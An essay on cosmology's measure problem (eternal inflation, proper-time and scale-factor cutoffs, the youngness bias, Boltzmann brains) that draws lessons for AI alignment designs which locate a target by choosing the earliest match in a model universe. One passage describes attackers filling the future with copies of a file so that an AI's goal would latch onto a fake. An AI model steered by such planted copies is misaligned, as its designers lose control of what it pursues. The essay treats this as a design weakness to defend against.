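# What cosmology's measure problem teaches about rules that select the earliest instance

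## Counting observers and picking the first match

The measure problem is cosmology's open question of how to calculate probabilities in a universe that grows without limit. In such a universe every kind of observer turns up infinitely often, so a statement like "most observers see a sky like ours" has no definite meaning without a rule for counting them. Physicists have proposed many rules since the 1990s, and several gave absurd answers.

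Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems the goals their designers intend, face a related choice. Their designs identify a person, a message or the AI itself inside a mathematical description of the whole universe. Many things in that universe may fit the same description, so the design needs a rule for choosing one, and an obvious one is to take the earliest. This rule and the ones used in cosmology both order events by time, so the ways the cosmological rules fail are useful tests for the AI designs.

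### Inflation, and why it may never end

Most cosmologists think a burst of extremely fast expansion, called inflation, came before the hot big bang. According to the theory, a field called the inflaton filled space with energy that did not thin out as space expanded. This state, called the "false vacuum", has repulsive gravity, so space grew exponentially. When the field dropped to a lower energy, it released hot matter and radiation, and the hot big bang began.

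In *Eternal inflation and its implications*, a 2006 conference talk, Guth, one of the theory's inventors, listed what inflation explains. Sixty or seventy successive expansions by a factor of e (about 2.7) are enough to account for the roughly 10^90 particles in the visible universe. The background radiation left over from the big bang is uniform to one part in 100,000, even between regions that could never have exchanged a signal without inflation. Inflation explains this uniformity because those regions were in contact before the expansion pulled them apart. One second after the big bang, the density of matter had to be within one part in 10^15 of the value that makes space flat, and inflation drives it to that value from almost any starting point.

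The evidence remains indirect. *Analytic Singular Slow-roll Inflation* (2026) calls inflation the primary theory of the earliest era but adds that observations have so far only constrained it. A curling pattern in the polarisation of the background radiation would be the decisive sign. *Inflation in a nutshell* (2026) reports that data the Atacama Cosmology Telescope released in 2025 have also weakened the case for some versions of inflation that earlier measurements favoured.

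The false vacuum decays like a radioactive substance, with some fraction of it turning into ordinary space in any given interval. But it also expands, and in any workable model it expands much faster than it decays. Guth illustrates this with a strip of false vacuum that triples in length at each step while a third of it decays. The first step leaves two inflating strips, each as long as the original, and one region where inflation has ended. After ten steps there are 1,024 inflating strips and 1,023 such regions, and the process continues without end. Guth calls the regions where inflation has ended pocket universes, and ours would be one of them.

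Inflation can also be eternal in models with no long-lived false vacuum, where a field rolls steadily down a slope of energy. In the time it takes lengths to grow by a factor of e, volume grows by e³, so one region becomes about twenty regions of the original size. Quantum fluctuations push the field up in some of them and down in others. If the field in each region has more than a one in twenty chance of ending higher than it started, then on average more than one region is farther from the end of inflation than the original was, and the inflating volume keeps growing.

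Pocket universes can also start as bubbles. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, compares this to boiling water. A small region quantum tunnels into a state with different "constants of nature", then expands into the space around it. The requirement for eternal inflation is much the same as before: at least one false vacuum must decay more slowly than it expands (Freivogel, 2011, *Making predictions in the multiverse*).

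Guth thought eternal inflation was unavoidable in models of the first type but conceded that the argument for the rolling field was less rigorous. *Breaking Eternal Inflation* (2025) challenges that second argument. The standard argument treats quantum uncertainty as a real random kick to the field, but quantum theory provides no such kick unless something acts as a measurement. This objection doesn't hold in theories where quantum states collapse spontaneously, because the kicks are then real and eternal inflation is possible again. Janssen also stresses that nobody has verified the multiverse by experiment. The measure problem therefore depends on a plausible but unproven picture. The problem for AI designers depends on it less, since a rule that selects one match among many ought to work in every universe its designer considers possible.

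### Infinity divided by infinity

If the universe were merely huge, prediction would be simple. To compare two possible observations A and B, one would count how often each occurs and take the ratio:

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = \frac{N_A}{N_B}$$

To predict the energy density of empty space, for instance, one would count the observers who measure each value. In an eternally inflating universe these counts are infinite, so the ratio of any two is undefined on its own.

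Guth explains the difficulty with whole numbers. What fraction of them are odd? In the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4, …, one can stop after N numbers, work out the fraction and let N grow; the answer approaches 1/2. Now list them like this:

1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …

Two odd numbers come before each even one. Every whole number still appears exactly once, so the set is unchanged, but the same procedure now gives 2/3. The fraction therefore depends on the order as well as the set.

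Most people would say that the usual order of the whole numbers is the right one, but pocket universes have no such order. The natural choice would be the order in which they form, but relativity rules this out. All observers agree on which of two events came first if a signal could travel from one to the other. Otherwise the events are spacelike separated, and observers moving differently can disagree about the order. Each pocket universe fills the whole region that signals from its birth can reach, so no other pocket can form there. The births of any two pockets are therefore spacelike separated, and there is no fact about which pocket is older.

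Physicists disagree about what the measure problem means for inflation as a science. *How unitary cosmology generalizes thermodynamics and solves the inflationary entropy problem* (2011) argues that, strictly speaking, inflation makes no testable predictions until the problem is solved. Freivogel is more hopeful that a theory of quantum gravity will eventually define the ratio. Meanwhile, cosmologists choose an order and check whether the results make sense.

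### Measures, time cutoffs and global time

A measure is a rule that assigns relative probabilities to kinds of event when each kind occurs infinitely often. The simplest measures are time cutoffs, and these need a global time, meaning a time label that covers the whole universe. Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, set out the recipe:

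1. Choose a finite region of space at one moment and label it time zero.
2. From every point in it, draw the path of a freely falling particle into the future, with a clock on each path.
3. Stop each path when its clock reads some cutoff value τ_c. The paths have now swept out a finite region of spacetime.
4. Count the events of type A and type B in that region, and take the ratio.
5. Let τ_c go to infinity. The limit of the ratio is the relative probability.

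The recipe doesn't specify what the clocks measure. Proper-time clocks tick like ordinary watches, while scale-factor clocks advance one unit each time lengths in the space around them grow by a factor of e. *Global structure of the multiverse and the measure problem* (2013) describes the choice as "largely arbitrary", but its effects are enormous. A proper-time cutoff exponentially favours the regions that inflate fastest, while a scale-factor cutoff gives them no preference. Proper time also gives overwhelming weight to observers who arise soon after their pocket forms, which is called the youngness bias. Other measures risk predicting that typical observers are Boltzmann brains, which are minds assembled by random fluctuations, with false memories.

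"Type of event" also needs a definition, and Guth and Vanchurin's applies directly to the AI case. They model the universe as a growing grid of pixels, each with a value for the state of the fields there. A "microstory" is a finite list of pixel values and their relative positions, and it matches at a place if every pixel on the list has the value given for it. A "story", such as a coin landing heads, is the set of all microstories that count as that event. Any microstory that the laws of physics allow will match infinitely many times.

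### The earliest-instance rule

A time cutoff asks how common the matches are. An earliest-instance rule asks which one comes first. Given a description D and a time function t, let M(D) be the set of all things in the model universe that fit D. The rule selects

$$x^* = \underset{x \in M(D)}{\arg\min}\; t(x)$$

that is, the match with the smallest t.

The rule works only if there is a first match. In Guth and Vanchurin's model, if there is any match, there is a first one, because their universe is finite at each moment and so contains only finitely many matches before any given time. In a universe that was infinite from the start, infinitely many matches could tie for first, and the rule would need a way to break the tie.

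Picking the earliest match would appeal to an AI designer because it protects against copies. Suppose the AI's goal refers to a particular file, and the design locates that file by searching a model of the universe for its exact sequence of bits. Anyone who wants to control the AI could then fill the future with files that contain the same bits, each in a setting they chose. If the rule weighted every match equally, it would almost certainly select one of these fakes. A rule that picks the earliest match would ignore them, however many there are.

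In *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson describe a design that locates "blobs", long strings of bits stored in the physical world. They have it prefer the world-states that are "closest in time" so that attackers cannot make it locate their own blobs instead.

The protection works because a copy lies in the causal future of its original, so under relativity every observer agrees that the copy came later. To preserve this order, the function t must increase along every path that a signal can take. But *Global structure of the multiverse and the measure problem* notes that the surfaces of equal time in cutoff measures are not necessarily spacelike, so a signal could in principle arrive at an event with a smaller t than the one it left. And when no signal connects two matches, such as those in different pocket universes, which one is first depends on the choice of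 t just as much as a cosmologist's ratio does.

### Weighing possible universes

The rule also needs a universe to search, and nobody knows the exact laws and starting state of ours. One answer is to consider every universe that a computer program could generate and give more weight to the simpler ones.

The standard way to measure simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, or description length. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defines the complexity of a string of symbols as the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal computer. A string of a million zeros has a very short description, while a typical random string of 1,000 digits has none much shorter than itself.

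Ray Solomonoff's prior turns description length into probability. A program of n bits adds a weight of 2^−n to whatever it outputs, so each extra bit halves the weight. A string therefore gets more weight if the programs that produce it are shorter or more numerous, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains.

Both quantities are less objective than they may look. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that switching to a different universal computer changes complexities by at most a constant, but for any one string this constant can be as large as you like. The prior is also uncomputable, so a real system could only approximate it. Leake and Persson use a weighting of this kind both for the starting state of the universe and for the procedures that read a blob out of it.

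### Opposite ends of the same list

Cutoffs and earliest-instance rules can use the same model universe, definition of a match and clock. They can still give different results, because a cutoff depends on what happens at late times, while an earliest-instance rule depends on what happens early.

To apply a cutoff, cosmologists count everything up to a late time and then take that time to infinity, so only the late universe affects the probabilities. Guth and Vanchurin point out that changing anything before any given finite time leaves the probabilities the same. Freivogel likewise says that any finite number of early observations can be ignored. Cosmologists mostly welcome this because it lets them make predictions without knowing how the universe began.

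An earliest-instance rule uses only the first match, so nothing after that match affects the result, but adding a single earlier match replaces it. For example, moving 8 to the front of the usual list of whole numbers changes the first even number from 2 to 8, while the fraction of even numbers is still 1/2.

The same contrast appears in Guth's strip. Of the 1,023 pocket universes that exist after ten steps, 512 formed in the last step, and the newest pockets make up more than half of the count however long one waits. They have no effect on which pocket was first. An earliest-instance rule therefore avoids the distortion that late arrivals cause in many counts, but it depends heavily on the early universe, which a cutoff can disregard, and on whatever happens to match there.

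The two rules also fail in different ways. A measure is a hypothesis about what we should expect to see, so observation can count against it. For example, a measure that predicts a much younger universe than ours is wrong. An earliest-instance rule predicts nothing, because its designer simply stipulates it. It fails if the first match is not what the designer meant, and that error may leave no visible sign.

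## Proper-time counting and the youngness bias, 1993 to 2008

The proper-time cutoff, which dates events by ordinary clocks, is the clearest example of a measure that predicts too young a universe. It was one of the first measures that cosmologists studied closely, and it had attractive features.

### A distribution that stops changing

Andrei Linde began weighting regions by their physical volume in the 1980s. In *Stationary Universe* (1993), Linde and Mezhlumian worked out how much of the universe, under this weighting, has the inflaton field at each possible value at late times. The answer depends on whether one counts points or volume. Almost every point in the starting region leaves inflation within about 10^−35 second, so a distribution over points never settles down. A distribution over volume does settle, because the few places that go on inflating keep expanding and soon account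 for nearly all the volume.

Let P(φ, t) be the volume in which the field has the value φ at time t. The equation for P combines the field's downhill roll, its quantum jolts and the expansion of space, which is faster where the field has more energy. Its solutions grow exponentially at different rates, and the fastest soon outgrows the rest:

$$P(\phi,t)\;\to\; e^{\lambda t}\,\pi(\phi)$$

The volume at every value of φ then grows at the same rate λ, so the fractions stop changing. Reaching this state typically takes about 10^−40 second.

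Regions with a low field expand slowly, yet their total volume grows as fast as that of regions with a high field. Linde and Mezhlumian explain that most low-field volume comes from regions that first fluctuated up to nearly the Planck density, where known theories of gravity break down, expanded there at close to the maximum rate, and then came back down. Their result also depends on inflation shutting off at about that density, which they argued for but could not derive.

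*From the Big Bang Theory to the Theory of a Stationary Universe*, a longer paper from the same year by Linde, Linde and Mezhlumian, called this property global stationarity. The universe as a whole never stops growing, but its composition stays the same. Linde and Mezhlumian compared the universe to a tree that branches without end and bears an apple wherever inflation stops. Nobody can tell how old the tree is by looking at one part of it.

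Proper-time counting was attractive because its results did not depend on how inflation began. Guth gave a numerical example in *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics*, a talk from 1999. Suppose one type of inflation is 10^1,000,000 times more likely to start than another, but the other expands 0.001 per cent faster. With a time constant of 10^−37 second, the faster type fills more volume after one second by a factor of roughly 10^(4×10^31), and the slower type's initial advantage makes no detectable difference. Tegmark (2004), in *What does inflation really predict?*, called this independence from the starting state one of the most appealing features of ordering events by proper time.

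The proper-time cutoff gives these same fixed fractions. In an exponentially growing universe, almost everything that happens before the cutoff happens just before it, so the totals have the same proportions as the latest moment. This concentration of events just before the cutoff also causes the youngness bias.

### Why the young outnumber the old

Suppose that pocket universes form at a rate Ce^{λs} at time s, and let f(a) be the rate at which observers arise in a pocket of age a. An observer who arises at age a in a pocket that formed at time s does so at time s + a. A cutoff at time T includes this observer only if s is at most T − a. The number of observers who arise at age a and make the cutoff is therefore

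$$N(a)= f(a)\int_0^{T-a} C e^{\lambda s}\,ds \;\approx\; \frac{C}{\lambda}\,f(a)\,e^{\lambda (T-a)}$$

and for two different ages the ratio is

$$\frac{N(a_1)}{N(a_2)}=\frac{f(a_1)}{f(a_2)}\;e^{\lambda (a_2-a_1)}$$

T has dropped out, so moving the cutoff later does not reduce the bias. Following a single pocket through its whole history would give weight f(a) to observers of age a. The cutoff multiplies this weight by e^{−λa}.

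Guth used a toy model to show where the extra factor comes from. At step n, 2^n pockets form, and each lasts for many steps with observers spread evenly through its life. If one counts every observer who lives before a given date, the average observer lives only a step or so after their pocket formed. If one instead counts every observer who ever lives in the pockets formed before that date, the average observer lives halfway through a pocket's life. The universe is the same in both cases, but the first method cuts recent pockets off partway through their histories, and most pockets are recent, as in Guth's strip of false vacuum. Guth said he did not know which method, if either, was right.

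The size of the bias depends entirely on λ. Guth and Vanchurin estimate that 1/λ is about 10^−38 second for proper time if the fastest inflation happens at the energy of grand unified theories, which merge three of the four forces of nature. In that case, arising one second sooner multiplies the count by about exp(10^38), a number with about 4 × 10^37 digits.

If 1/λ were near 14 billion years, roughly the timescale on which the universe expands today, observers who arose a billion years sooner would have their count multiplied by e^{1/14}, an increase of about 7 per cent. A scale-factor cutoff gives a similar but somewhat larger bias, because volume grows as the cube of length. *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* (2008) compares observers who measure the background radiation at 2.73 K today with observers who measured it at 2.9 K a billion years ago.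 Space has grown by about a fifth in volume between those two temperatures, so the earlier group gets about 20 per cent more weight, a bias too small for any observation to detect.

### What the proper-time cutoff predicts

In the mid-1990s Linde, Linde and Mezhlumian found that the proper-time measure puts us near the centre of a large spherical region of unusually low density. Regions that spend less time in the last stage of inflation end up less dense, and they also heat up sooner, so the measure gives them more weight.

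Guth drew a simpler consequence, which he called the youngness paradox. Our pocket must be at least as old as t_min, the shortest time in which a civilisation as advanced as ours can develop. If another civilisation in it were one second ahead of us, the pocket would have to be at least one second older than t_min. With Guth's time constant of 10^−37 second, such pockets are rarer by a factor of about exp(10^37). The measure therefore implies that nobody in the visible universe is even a second ahead of us. Guth said this might explain why searches for alien signals have failed, but he thought it more plausible that the measure was wrong.

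Tegmark turned the bias into a prediction that astronomers had already tested. The background radiation cools as a pocket ages, so an observer who finds it below some temperature must live in a pocket older than a certain age, a(T). The probability is then

$$P(\text{temperature below } T)\approx e^{-\lambda\, a(T)}$$

With a typical rate of inflation, the probability for 3 K is about 10^(−10^56). The measured temperature is 2.73 K. Tegmark wrote that few theories had ever failed with greater statistical significance.

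### Boltzmann babies

Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, tried to state the problem precisely and see whether a small change could fix it. They held that a measure, like any other theory, should be simple, general and well defined, and that one should modify or drop it if it conflicts with observation. The proper-time measure was already not well defined, because freely falling paths cross wherever matter clumps, and a point beyond a crossing has more than one clock reading. To avoid this, they worked with a perfectly smooth universe, but conceded that such a universe leaves out all known observers.

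Their first model treats each new pocket as a box whose walls do not spread into the surrounding space. Time inside the box runs in step with the clocks outside. If H is the expansion rate of the fastest-inflating state, the growth rate λ is 3H, and the derivation above gives a probability for age a of

$$\frac{dp}{da}\propto f(a)\,e^{-3Ha}$$

They expect H in string theory to be close to the highest rate that known physics allows, so the bias is even stronger than in Guth and Vanchurin's estimate. For every observer who lives 13.7 billion years after a local big bang, about exp(10^60) live at 13 billion years.

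A box of this kind contradicts the geometry of a real bubble. The wall of a bubble accelerates outwards to nearly the speed of light, and the space inside is infinite and negatively curved. Particles that cross the wall at different places carry clocks that disagree about how long ago the bubble formed. The second model follows these clocks through the wall. For a point at distance ξ from the centre, in units of the radius of curvature, the time since the bubble formed at t_form is

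$$t-t_{\text{form}} = a+\frac{1}{H}\left(\xi+e^{-\xi}-1+\dots\right)$$

Because the extra delay depends only on position, the probability is the product of a position factor and an age factor. The age factor is the same as in the box. The position factor implies that most observers are within a few curvature radii of the centre, so only a finite part of each infinite pocket contributes much to the count. This is why the crude model gave the right answer.

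The paper next considers temperature, since nobody observes age directly. The average temperature of the background radiation falls as a^{−2/3}, from 3.3 K at 10 billion years to 2.7 K now, and at any given age it varies from place to place by about one part in 100,000. The calculation excludes observers who live before 10 billion years, so that these formulas are used only where they are reliable. The factor e^{−3Ha} falls so steeply that practically all the remaining observers live at that limit, so the predicted temperature is 3.3 K, give or take one part in 100,000. Under this formula, the probability of observing 2.7 K is roughly exp(−3 × 10^8), and an earlier limit makes the conflict worse.

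If nothing limits it, the bias towards early times places the typical observer before there were stars or planets. Evolution cannot produce anyone that early, but f(a) is not exactly zero, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle assemble an observer in the hot, dense young universe. Such fluctuations are extraordinarily rare. But observers who evolve more than 13 billion years later have fewer pockets to live in, by a factor of around exp(10^61), so they are outnumbered if the chance of a fluctuation is greater than one in exp(10^61). Bousso and colleagues did not calculate that chance, but they concluded from the size of the factor that observers formed by fluctuations dominate. They named these observers Boltzmann babies, the early counterparts of the Boltzmann brains that form in a cold and nearly empty late universe.

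### Why our own data do not rescue the measure

The bias remains even if we count only observers who know, as we do, that their universe is old and cold. Tegmark applied a mild version of this restriction and found that, among observers who measure a background radiation temperature below 4 K, the fraction who measure it below 3 K is still only about 10^(−10^55.6). The bias depends on differences in age, so it reappears within whatever range the data leave open. Before the radiation was first measured in 1965, physicists had no objection to a value of 5 K. Someone who trusted the proper-time cutoff and knew only that the temperature was 5 K or less would have been almost certain that it was close to 5 K.

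Suppose, then, that we count only observers who measure exactly 2.7 K. They could live 13.7 billion years after the big bang, or earlier in an unusually cold patch. In the calculation that starts at 10 billion years, requiring a cold patch reduces the number of observers by a factor of about exp(3 × 10^8), while waiting another 3.7 billion years reduces it by a factor of far more than exp(10^60). Nearly everyone who measures 2.7 K is therefore in an unusually cold patch.

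Adding more data, such as the ages of stars and the contents of our history books, excludes the observers in cold patches whose other evidence differs from ours. It doesn't exclude observers in early fluctuations that happen to reproduce all our data. The history in those observers' records never happened, and their next observation of the sky would almost certainly contradict it. An earliest-instance rule could have a similar problem, because a more detailed description of the target rules out many wrong matches but can't rule out a fluctuation that reproduces every detail.

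Another option, proposed by the physicists Hartle and Srednicki, is to drop the assumption that we are typical and ask only whether some observer somewhere sees what we see. Bousso and colleagues answered that in a large enough universe, someone obtains every possible result of every experiment. Under Hartle and Srednicki's rule, we therefore could not count any experiment against a theory until we knew how many other laboratories there were.

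### Attempts to reset the clock

Linde (2007), in *Towards a gauge invariant volume-weighted probability measure for eternal inflation*, attributed the bias to comparing regions at different stages of growth. In his example, two kinds of region eventually grow at the same exponential rate, but one kind takes longer to appear. At any given moment, the kind that appears later is behind by a factor that depends only on the delay. Linde proposed starting a separate clock for each kind when its steady growth begins, and comparing the two kinds when the same time has passed on each clock.

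Bousso and colleagues looked for a general version of this idea. They multiplied the count for each kind of observation by exp(3HΔt), where Δt is the time it takes to produce that kind, and tried several definitions of Δt.

They first took Δt to be the age at which the average background temperature reaches the observed value. This would work if the temperature were the same everywhere. Because it varies, observers in cold patches of a young universe are weighted as if they had waited for the average to fall that low, so the measure predicts the lowest possible temperature.

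Another definition dated each kind of observation by its first occurrence. That date depends on accidents, such as when one particular quantum event occurs. Using the time at which the expected number of occurrences reaches one would avoid the accidents, but then the probabilities no longer add correctly. If an experiment can give "up" or "down", the first result of either kind is expected sooner than the first "up" or the first "down". The corrected probabilities of the two outcomes therefore sum to more than the corrected probability of "up or down". An earliest-instance rule is also sensitive to early accidents, but it avoids the addition problem because it selects one thing and assigns no probabilities.

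Starting the clock when a kind of observation begins to grow at the steady rate made no difference, since every temperature reaches that stage at almost the same moment. The last definition counted each observation as if it had happened at the bubble wall. This removed the bias towards early times, but it also meant that late observations were no longer given less weight, so the endless number of late Boltzmann brains dominated the count.

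Bousso and colleagues did not rule out a workable definition. *Stationary Measure in the Multiverse* (2008) defends Linde's approach against the objection about temperature variations. It argues that the objection relies on an average temperature from the old, uncorrected measure, and that one should calculate the probability of each possible cosmic history separately.

### "Most universes are young"

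A simpler reply is that there is nothing to fix. New pocket universes form at an increasing rate, so most of those that exist at any moment are new. Similarly, most people in a country with a fast-growing population are young, and it isn't paradoxical that some are seventy.

This is a fair description of the population, but under the proper-time cutoff the population also determines what we should expect to see. A seventy-year-old in a young country is unusual by a factor of perhaps fifty. Under the cutoff, we are unusual by a factor of about exp(10^60) compared with observers only 700 million years younger. Our observations therefore refute the count if it is supposed to give their probability. Without that role, the count may still be accurate, but it isn't a measure, and we again have no way to say what a typical observer sees.

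Linde took the second option for the original 1993 distribution. He called youngness "a paradox rather than a problem", because he and his colleagues had never meant that distribution for questions about observers. For those questions, he proposed comparing how much volume passes through a particular stage, such as the end of inflation, regardless of how long afterwards observers appear. Bousso and colleagues objected that a measure is incomplete if it cannot predict the temperature a typical observer finds. It also cannot count observers, so it cannot explain the low energy of empty space by the fact that observers could not arise if that energy were much higher. The bias also still affects what happens before the end of inflation. There it favours pockets that inflated only briefly, and so predicts that space is strongly curved.

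The restriction does help with quantities that hardly change as a pocket ages. *Self-Organised Localisation* (2021) uses proper-time weighting for a field whose value barely changes after inflation. The field has almost the same value in a pocket 13.7 billion years old as in a new one, so the bias towards new pockets does not distort the prediction. The paper leaves open whether the bias returns through the inflaton.

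*The Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2007) offers a different defence. In relativity, there is no fact about which of two pockets formed first, so the excess of young pockets could be an artefact of the chosen time coordinate. This defence does not work for the proper-time cutoff, which uses that coordinate to make its predictions. It would also fail if a field extending through the whole universe singled out a direction of time, because observers could use the field as a clock. Every pocket would then have an objective formation time, and the paper concludes that physicists would have to take the youngness paradox seriously.

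## Observers made by fluctuation, 2002 to 2008

A counting rule can also place typical observers far too late. Long after the last stars burn out, life no longer evolves, but random fluctuations still occasionally assemble a brain, over unlimited time and space. Vilenkin writes in *Freak observers and the measure of the multiverse* that Martin Rees was the first to discuss such disembodied brains, in 1997. Albrecht and Sorbo later named them after Ludwig Boltzmann, who had suggested in the 1890s that the world we see might be a huge fluctuation in a universe otherwise at equilibrium.

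### Why empty space stays warm

The expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a positive cosmological constant, which means that empty space has an energy, called vacuum energy, whose density stays constant as space expands. De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse*, put this density at about three times that of matter today. Matter thins out as space expands, so in ten billion years vacuum energy will dominate completely. Space will then be close to de Sitter space, which contains only vacuum energy and expands exponentially at a constant rate H.

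An observer in de Sitter space has a horizon, a distance beyond which no light will ever arrive. Gibbons and Hawking showed in 1977 that this observer would also detect heat radiation, at the temperature

$$T=\frac{\hbar H}{2\pi k}$$

For our vacuum this is 2.3 × 10^−30 K. Because H stays constant, the temperature never falls any further.

At any temperature above zero, energy sometimes gathers in one place by chance. An object of mass M appears at a rate of roughly

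$$\Gamma \sim e^{-Mc^2/kT}$$

Equivalently, the rate is about e^(−ΔS), where ΔS is the drop in the horizon's entropy when the object forms. For a one-kilogram object at the temperature of our vacuum, ΔS is about 3 × 10^69.

Published estimates vary enormously, partly because other vacua may be much hotter and partly because physicists disagree about what counts as a brain. De Simone and colleagues define a minimal Boltzmann brain as anything that reproduces an ordinary observer's memories and thoughts and lasts about a second, long enough to register one more observation. Page considers vacuum fluctuations, which need no heat. In these, a brain and an equal amount of antimatter appear together and soon vanish. In *Is Our Universe Decaying at an Astronomical Rate?* (2006), Page reduced the exponent for this process from 10^50 to 10^42.

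| What forms | Assumptions | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solar system where observers evolve | Horizon at 10^12 m | exp(−10^85) | De Simone and colleagues |
| A 1 kg brain that tidal forces do not disable | Horizon at 10^8 m | exp(−10^51) | De Simone and colleagues |
| A 1 kg brain, ignoring tidal forces | Horizon at 1 m | exp(−10^43) | De Simone and colleagues |
| A 1 kg brain and its antimatter | 30 cm apart | exp(−10^42) | Page |
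| A computer made of massless gas | 10^16 bits | at most exp(−10^21) | De Simone and colleagues |
| A computer at the physical limit of information storage | 10^16 bits | at most exp(−10^16) | De Simone and colleagues |

Nobody knows how to build either computer. A loose definition of a brain can also give absurd results. The formula for massless gas implies that "brains" with a radius of 200 light-years form freely in our universe today. De Simone and colleagues reject them because heat from the background radiation would scramble any information they held.

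The exact rate hardly matters for the argument that follows, because if fluctuations continue forever at any rate above zero, they produce infinitely many brains.

### Dyson, Kleban and Susskind's sealed box

In 2002, Dyson, Kleban and Susskind, in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant*, treated the region inside the horizon as a sealed box. If gas starts in one corner of a box, it spreads out and reaches equilibrium. After an immensely long time, though, chance collisions bring all the molecules back to the corner. If S is the entropy at equilibrium, a return to a state of lower entropy S′ takes a time of about exp(S − S′). The region inside our horizon has an equilibrium entropy of about 10^120, and the start of inflation had an entropy of perhaps 10^10. A new round of inflation should therefore begin about once every exp(10^120) years. (At this size, the choice of unit makes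 no difference.)

The wait is harmless because nobody is there to notice it. The problem is that other fluctuations produce livable worlds far more often. The matter we can observe has an entropy of about 10^100, so roughly exp(10^100) microscopic states look like our world. Only exp(10^10) of them could have developed from inflation. The rest have histories full of coincidences, and they are overwhelmingly more common in a universe that runs through its states at random.

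Worlds unlike ours would be more common still. Dyson and colleagues imagined one with the same stars and chemical elements but background radiation at 10 K instead of the 2.7 K we observe. In a normal history, the extra heat would have destroyed fragile atomic nuclei early on. But the laws of physics are reversible, so some starting state, however contrived, leads to this world. The extra radiation gives it more entropy, and so more microscopic states, so a typical observer should see 10 K. Dyson and colleagues concluded that our universe may have no true cosmological constant.

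They also asked what would happen if something outside the system had started it in a low-entropy state. The first livable era would then have a normal history, but the later ones would outnumber it and almost all be strange. A rule that selects the first livable era would pick the normal one, while in a count of all eras it would be negligible.

An entire livable world is also a larger fluctuation than an observer requires. A single galaxy is far more likely to form by chance than a whole universe of galaxies, and a lone brain is more likely still. The typical observer in this picture is therefore about the smallest thing that can count as an observer.

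### Page's deadline

Page used the same reasoning to estimate how long the universe can last. In *The Lifetime of the Universe* (2005), he calculated that with a true cosmological constant, brains would outnumber ordinary observers after about 10^60 years. That would make us highly atypical, so he predicted that the universe would end before then. *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* (Page, 2006) gave a much shorter limit.

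The later argument assumes that our vacuum can decay. A bubble of a different vacuum would appear at random, expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If A is the number of bubbles that start per unit of volume and time, a place survives only if no bubble has started anywhere in its past light cone, the region from which a signal could have reached it. In de Sitter space this region grows by 4π/3H³ per unit of time, so the chance of survival falls as e^(−κt), where κ = 4πA/3H³. Meanwhile, the volume of any expanding region grows as e^(3Ht). The expected number of brains in a region that starts with one unit of volume is

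$$N_{\text{brains}} = \Gamma\int_0^\infty e^{(3H-\kappa)t}\,dt$$

where Γ is now the rate per unit of volume. The same region contains only a finite number of ordinary observers, because its stars eventually die. The integral is finite only if κ is greater than 3H, so the vacuum must decay faster than space grows, however small Γ is.

The measured expansion limits the universe's half-life from now to at most 19 billion years, or about 16 billion using the central values of the data. Page calculated that the universe had at least a 4 per cent chance of ending before today. Averaged over the world's population, the present risk is equivalent to at least seven deaths a century.

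Page was not sure of this conclusion. The decay rate could not be much more than a thousand times the minimum, or our existence this late would be surprising. In one string-theory model, this range fixes the mass of a hypothetical particle, the gravitino, to within 0.6 per cent, and Page knew of no reason why the mass should fall in that range. He saw several ways to avoid the conclusion: the dark energy might fade, brains might be unable to form, or counting within an expanding region might be the wrong method in an infinite universe. Most replies concerned the counting method.

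### Counting only what one observer can reach

Bousso and Freivogel, in *A paradox in the global description of the multiverse*, extended Page's argument to every kind of pocket universe. String theory seems to allow about 10^500 kinds of vacuum, many long-lived. If even one of them can hold observers and decays more slowly than it grows, it produces infinitely many Boltzmann brains for each finite group of ordinary observers, and Boltzmann dominance follows. One model gave our vacuum a lifetime of about exp(10^10), but the lifetime would have to be nearer exp(10^3) to meet Page's deadline.

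Bousso and Freivogel attributed the problem to counting over the whole universe. They proposed counting only within a causal diamond, the region that a single observer could both influence and receive signals from. In de Sitter space, the diamond settles at a constant size, so the growth term 3H disappears from Page's integral. The expected number of brains becomes Γ/κ, where Γ is now the rate for the whole diamond. A single bubble can also replace everything inside the diamond, which is impossible in a region that keeps growing exponentially.

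The vacuum then only has to decay before the first brain is likely to form, and a brain may take exponentially longer than 20 billion years to form. The condition must still hold in every vacuum that can contain a brain, including small, hot vacuums. Bousso and Freivogel thought this plausible but could not prove it.

Linde replied in *Sinks in the Landscape, Boltzmann Brains, and the Cosmological Constant Problem* that the local method also depends on where the observer's path begins. A path that starts in a high-energy vacuum can pass through an ordinary big bang on the way down, but one that starts in the lowest-energy vacuum must first jump to a higher energy, and brains form much more often than such jumps happen. One well-known theory of the universe's origin implies that most universes start in the lowest-energy vacuum, so most of their observers would be brains.

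### The competition of rates

Linde kept the whole universe in the count but took account of new pockets. At any late cutoff, pockets of age a are rarer by the factor e^(−λa) that causes the youngness bias. Adding this factor to Page's integral gives

$$\frac{N_{\text{brains}}}{N_{\text{ordinary}}}\;\propto\;\Gamma\int_0^\infty e^{(3H-\kappa-\lambda)a}\,da=\frac{\Gamma}{\lambda+\kappa-3H}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. Otherwise the ratio is infinite.

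| Way of counting | Brains per ordinary observer | When ordinary observers are the majority |
|---|---|---|
| One expanding region over all time | Γ/(κ − 3H) | The vacuum decays faster than space grows |
| One causal diamond | Γ/κ | The vacuum decays faster than brains form |
| Scale-factor cutoff | about Γ/κ | The vacuum decays faster than brains form |
| Proper-time cutoff | Γ/3(H₂ − H) | New pockets form faster than brains |

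H₂ is the expansion rate of the fastest-inflating vacuum. Under the proper-time cutoff, λ is about 3H₂, large enough that the vacuum need not decay. Linde estimated the ratio at 10^(−10^50). Under scale-factor time, λ and 3H almost cancel, so the outcome depends only on decay.

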